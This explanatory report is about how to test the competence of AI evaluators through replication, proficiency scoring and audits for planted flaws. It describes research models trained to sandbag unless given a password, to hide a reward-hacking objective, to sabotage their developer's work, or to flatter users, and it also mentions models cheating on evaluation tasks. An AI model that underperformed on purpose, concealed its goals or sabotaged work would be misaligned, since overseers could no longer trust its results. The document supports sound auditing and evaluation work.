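Even a successful rotation teaches some skills that will soon be out of date. A sign-off could expire after a year, or sooner if the agency begins to test models much more capable than those its staff trained on. The pair would then spend a week at the host's offices and repeat part of the assessment. AISI's July incident is good evidence that a safe practice can become unsafe as models improve, but no study has established how quickly an evaluator's skills decay. The best evidence for monthly contact is the Kenyan trial, which is only suggestive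 because the researchers did not randomly choose which pairs kept meeting.

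## Testing whether an organisation can work alone

At the end of a rotation, an experienced evaluator signs off two trainees, but the minister who relies on the cybersecurity agency needs to know whether the whole team can run and interpret a test without the partner checking its decisions. There seems to be no established test of this ability for AI evaluators. But chemistry laboratories have faced a similar problem for decades, and researchers who plant faults in AI models have already built much of what such a test would need.

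### Evidence that falls short

Organisations usually cite their staff numbers, course certificates and published reports as evidence that they can work alone. A large staff shows that an organisation has money and can recruit. A certificate shows that someone completed a course and perhaps passed the provider's own examination. The World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries used public information, which can show whether a government has an evaluation office but not whether that office's evaluations would be correct.

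Readers of a published report cannot see what the team missed, even if the report seems more convincing, and poor elicitation tends to make a report more reassuring. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality. This would work best if they also shared code and transcripts, since readers are unlikely to learn from a summary that a model ran out of space before it could answer.

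Complying with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, cannot guarantee accurate results, according to FAPAS, which runs tests of laboratories. The standard therefore requires laboratories to take part in outside checks of their measurements.

### Replicating a published evaluation

Repeating a published evaluation is useful practice, and it can also be a test if the team has to explain any difference in the results. An open-weight model is the best target, because a developer can change or withdraw a model that it hosts itself. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) released a suitable set of models with *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, along with some of their transcripts and results. They had trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A new team could measure a model's score with and without the password, record the scores, and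 only then look at the published ones.

Suppose the published set-up solved 60 of 100 tasks and the new team's set-up solved 52. Both solved the same 50 tasks, the published set-up alone solved another ten, and the new team's alone solved another two. McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to check that their models really underperformed, uses only the 12 tasks where the results differ. If the difference were due to chance alone, those 12 would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time. The team should therefore look for a cause, starting with those 12 tasks.

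The team also needs to check its explanation. If it blames a limit on answer length, raising the limit should recover most of the ten lost tasks. Singapore's institute corrected its score this way during the network's first joint exercise.

Replicating an existing evaluation mainly tests whether a team can build, run and debug one. It is a weaker test of judgement, because the original evaluators have already chosen the tasks and decided when to stop elicitation.

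### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to several laboratories, which measure it without knowing the correct result. According to IUPAC, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, laboratories usually know that they are taking a test, but the material sometimes arrives disguised as an ordinary customer's sample. The organiser then turns each measurement into a score:

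z = (result − reference value) / standard deviation for the test

The standard deviation here is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable, not the variation in one laboratory's own results. Eurachem's *How can proficiency testing help my laboratory?* gives the usual bands. A z-score is satisfactory between −2 and 2, questionable between 2 and 3 in either direction, and unsatisfactory beyond that. LabRulez, a website for laboratory staff, traces the same bands to the standard ISO 13528:2022.

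Suppose an experienced evaluator finds that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the organiser sets the standard deviation at 5 percentage points. The new team reports 28%. Its z-score is (28 − 40)/5 = −2.4, which counts as questionable but not as a failure. The team should find out why its result is so low before it works for a client.

That verdict depends heavily on the organiser's choice of standard deviation. The same result would score −4 (unsatisfactory) with a standard deviation of 3 points, and −1.5 (satisfactory) with one of 8. In *Fitness for purpose*, the Analytical Methods Committee (2015) advises laboratories to worry about errors large enough to affect decisions. If the agency would shorten the hospitals' deadline at any score above 25%, 28% and 40% lead to the same decision. If the threshold were 35%, the team's mistake would keep the agency from shortening the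 deadline and leave hospitals exposed.

If results are normally distributed around the reference, about one competent team in 20 will score above 2 or below −2 by chance. Fewer than one in 1,000 would score below −2 twice in a row by chance, so the agency should take several tests before drawing a conclusion. All teams should also attempt the same tasks, each several times. If each team drew its own 50 tasks, sampling error alone would be about 7 points, more than the organiser was willing to accept.

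#### What to use as the reference

Nobody can add a known amount of hacking ability to a model the way a chemist can add a known quantity of pesticide to a sample. An organiser could instead use the average of the participants' scores as the reference value, but if most participants elicited the model's abilities badly, the average would be too low and the best team would appear to be wrong.

A result from one or more experienced evaluators is a better reference, provided its date is recorded, because evaluation methods can improve. Suppose better elicitation raises the experienced team's score on the same model from 40% to 52% over a year. A newcomer who reports 40% would have received zero, the best possible score, a year earlier, but now receives −2.4. The organiser would need to measure the reference again before each round and replace the model when it is too old to resemble the ones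 teams test at work.

Positive and negative scores also mean different things in AI evaluation, unlike in chemistry, where finding too much pesticide is as wrong as finding too little. A team with a surprisingly high score may have counted the model's cheating as success, or may have drawn out more of the model's ability than the experts did. The organiser should read that team's transcripts and, if the solutions are legitimate, raise the reference score.

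Password-locked models solve part of the problem because the organiser knows what the model can do when it receives the password. The team has to recover as much of that ability as it can without the password. Taylor and colleagues required a gap of at least 10 percentage points between performance with and without the password on one or more of the tests. They found that training a model on a single correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance. These models are therefore a fair test of whether a beginner knows this method, but Taylor and colleagues warn that their abilities may be easier to elicit than those of models that underperform for other reasons.

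Transcripts are easier to keep constant than models. An organiser could collect 200 transcripts, have several experts label which ones contain cheating, refusals or broken tasks, and ask each team to do the same. The experts will disagree about some cases, which the organiser should leave out or mark more leniently.

### Searching for planted flaws

Evaluators taking a proficiency test of this kind have to produce a number. Their job also requires them to notice problems that nobody has described to them, and the only way to know what they missed is to plant the problems beforehand.

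Anthropic ran what it called an auditing game in 2025. Its researchers gave a language model an objective related to reward hacking (earning high marks in training by exploiting faults in the marking) and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams of people who did not know the objective then investigated the model with a range of tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

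The result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. Access to the model and its training data may have mattered as much as skill. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, tools for examining the model's internal workings and a search of its training data were key to winning. Even a skilled team might fail if it could only chat with the model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

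Anthropic wanted to compare auditing tools, which was harder with human auditors because they differ in skill and cannot play again once they know the answer. An organiser comparing teams wants to measure those differences in skill, but still needs a new flaw for every round. The 2025 game has been published, so it can no longer serve as a secret test.

#### Missed flaws and false alarms

Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AISI, ran a harder game. One group trained five models, two that deliberately underperformed and three harmless decoys with odd habits such as switching languages. A second group of three or four people had to judge how likely each model was to be underperforming deliberately. A referee would declare the second group the winner only if it gave each underperforming model a probability of at least 90%, gave each decoy no more than 50%, and presented clear evidence.

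After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three decoys. They were then allowed to train the models and given another 80 person-hours, after which they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. A newcomer who failed this test would therefore have done no worse than specialists, so an organiser should have an experienced team take it first.

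*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on an easier problem. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. One Anthropic researcher, who does similar work in the company's real audits, classified all five correctly within two hours. He had help from an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations.

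The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was easy to miss among thousands of milder problems. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The game therefore tests whether a new team reads individual transcripts as well as summaries, which it will need to do at work. However, the game involved a single expert, so the result doesn't show how a beginner would do.

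Both games need decoys, because without them a team could get full marks by calling every model dangerous. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated auditor that examined an ordinary model with no planted quirk. Under two different instructions to the model, the auditor correctly concluded that it had none in only 49% and 53% of attempts. A company that had to investigate false alarms at that rate would soon start ignoring the team's warnings.

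#### Building a fair test

Organisers can start with AuditBench, a set of 56 models released by Sheshadri and colleagues. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models are suitable for practice, but because the behaviours are now public, an organiser could use the released software to plant new behaviours for a real test.

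The planted flaws also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed. A team that failed to find the behaviour in one of the other six might not have made a mistake, because there may have been little to find.

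Difficulty also varies widely. Averaged across different tools, an AI agent with ten guesses per model found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. A human team's score therefore means little without the score of an experienced team, or at least a standard AI agent, on the same models.

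Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a team finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, it scores 70%, but the 95% interval for its long-run rate runs from about 48% to 85%. With the same score on 80 flaws, the interval would narrow to about 59% to 79%. An organiser could reach 80 over several rounds, but the team's skill may change in the meantime.

Some flaws can be planted without a specially trained model. An organiser can hide a broken task in a benchmark, put a few clear breaches into a batch of transcripts, or leave a connection open to a harmless server that the organiser controls. These flaws are easy enough to plant in large numbers, and they test for the mistakes that a first team is most likely to make.

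### Watching a team at work

A team may find the right flaws by luck or report the right score after careless work. Accreditation bodies therefore send assessors to watch people do the job, and an experienced evaluator could do the same for a new AI team. The evaluator would watch a complete evaluation that a client needs, from the first conversation about the client's decision through to the final report.

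Most of an evaluation is uneventful, so the assessor should attend when the team makes a decision. For the agency's hospital test, that would include when the team checks the network, chooses whether to retry a failed run, argues over whether a solution counts as cheating, and decides to stop elicitation. The assessor asks for reasons but gives no advice, and steps in only to prevent harm. Planting one problem, such as a task with no legitimate solution, would show how the team responds when something goes wrong.

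This is the only one of the four tests that can show how a team reaches its conclusions, but it depends most on the assessor's opinion. Having two assessors write their judgements separately would reduce that problem, and neither should come from the partner that trained the team. People also behave better when someone is watching. Laboratories use disguised samples to reduce this effect, and the organiser of an AI test could likewise commission an apparently ordinary evaluation whose answer it already knows.

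The staff time required looks manageable. If each assessment took an experienced person five days, assessing 100 organisations would take 500 days, or a little over two people working full-time for a year. Having a second assessor on each assessment would double that.

For offline hacking tests on public models, the agency might reasonably claim to work alone once it has replicated a published result, scored between −2 and 2 in two proficiency tests, come close to an experienced team's score on planted flaws, and completed a witnessed evaluation without needing correction. This standard is a judgement, since no study has tested whether teams that meet it do better work afterwards.

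### What California requires

Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, told a workshop in October 2024 that there was little standardisation of auditing and certification, according to Freedom to Tinker. Two California laws from September 2026 begin to change that, but neither requires evaluators to show their skill in a practical test.

The text of AB 1405, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering from January 2029. Such an audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. To register, an auditor has to provide:

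- contact details and a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- the California laws under which it conducts audits, and any relevant certifications it holds
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods

An auditor can apparently register without any certifications. It must make sure that the people on each audit "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, but under the law the auditor itself judges this before the work starts. Licensed accountants can meet the requirement by following their own profession's rules on competence. Those rules will help with evidence and independence, but they don't require an accountant to have read a transcript. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

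The law could still support practical tests later. The state's Government Operations Agency may adopt further standards of competence. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so an inspector could ask for the files from an old audit and repeat part of the work.

SB 813 comes closer to assessing skill. It creates a voluntary designation for "independent verification organizations", which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications, proposed methods and documents that let the state check their claims. The state must consider whether they have staff with enough technical expertise. It must set its criteria by January 2028, or sooner under the governor's executive order. The law does not specify how applicants should demonstrate expertise, so the state could test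 whether they can find planted flaws, or it could accept a list of degrees.

### Whether accreditation would come too early

Accreditation could entrench today's methods while better ones are still appearing. A scheme set up in early 2026 might have approved open internet access for agents, the practice behind AISI's July incident. A more basic problem is that specialists in Taylor and colleagues' game could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance, yet a scheme might have certified organisations to do it.

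Testing might also hurt newcomers. Established evaluators would probably write the tests and supply the assessors, and they would have some reason to make entry hard for future competitors. Fees and months of preparation are a bigger burden for a firm of eight people than for Accenture. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a commission with power over auditors' registration, and a California State Assembly analysis records opposition from various technology trade associations.

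Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want accreditation, with several levels and separate endorsements for specialties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. They fear that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise without such checks. A scheme with several levels could let a new firm qualify for offline tests of public models long before it was ready to examine an unreleased one.

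Whether accreditation keeps evaluators using the same methods depends largely on what it measures. A rule that every evaluator must use Inspect, or spend three weeks on elicitation, would soon be out of date. A test that counts how many planted flaws a team finds leaves the team free to use any method, and the organiser can change the flaws each year. However, teams will practise finding the kinds of flaw that organisers know how to plant, and the test doesn't measure how well they find other kinds.

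Practical tests could also help organisations with no track record. A new university group, for example, has little to show a client except CVs. If it found 17 of 20 planted flaws when an experienced team found 16, it would have evidence of its skill that a course certificate could not give. To keep entry fair, a government institute could run the tests, charge small organisations little or nothing, and let any team take part.

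Laboratories use their proficiency test scores to find and correct problems, and FAPAS stresses that taking part does not make a laboratory accredited. AI evaluators could likewise start with a year or two of voluntary tests with private results, while organisers learn which tests distinguish good teams from poor ones. California's registration duty takes effect at the start of 2029, which leaves enough time for several rounds.
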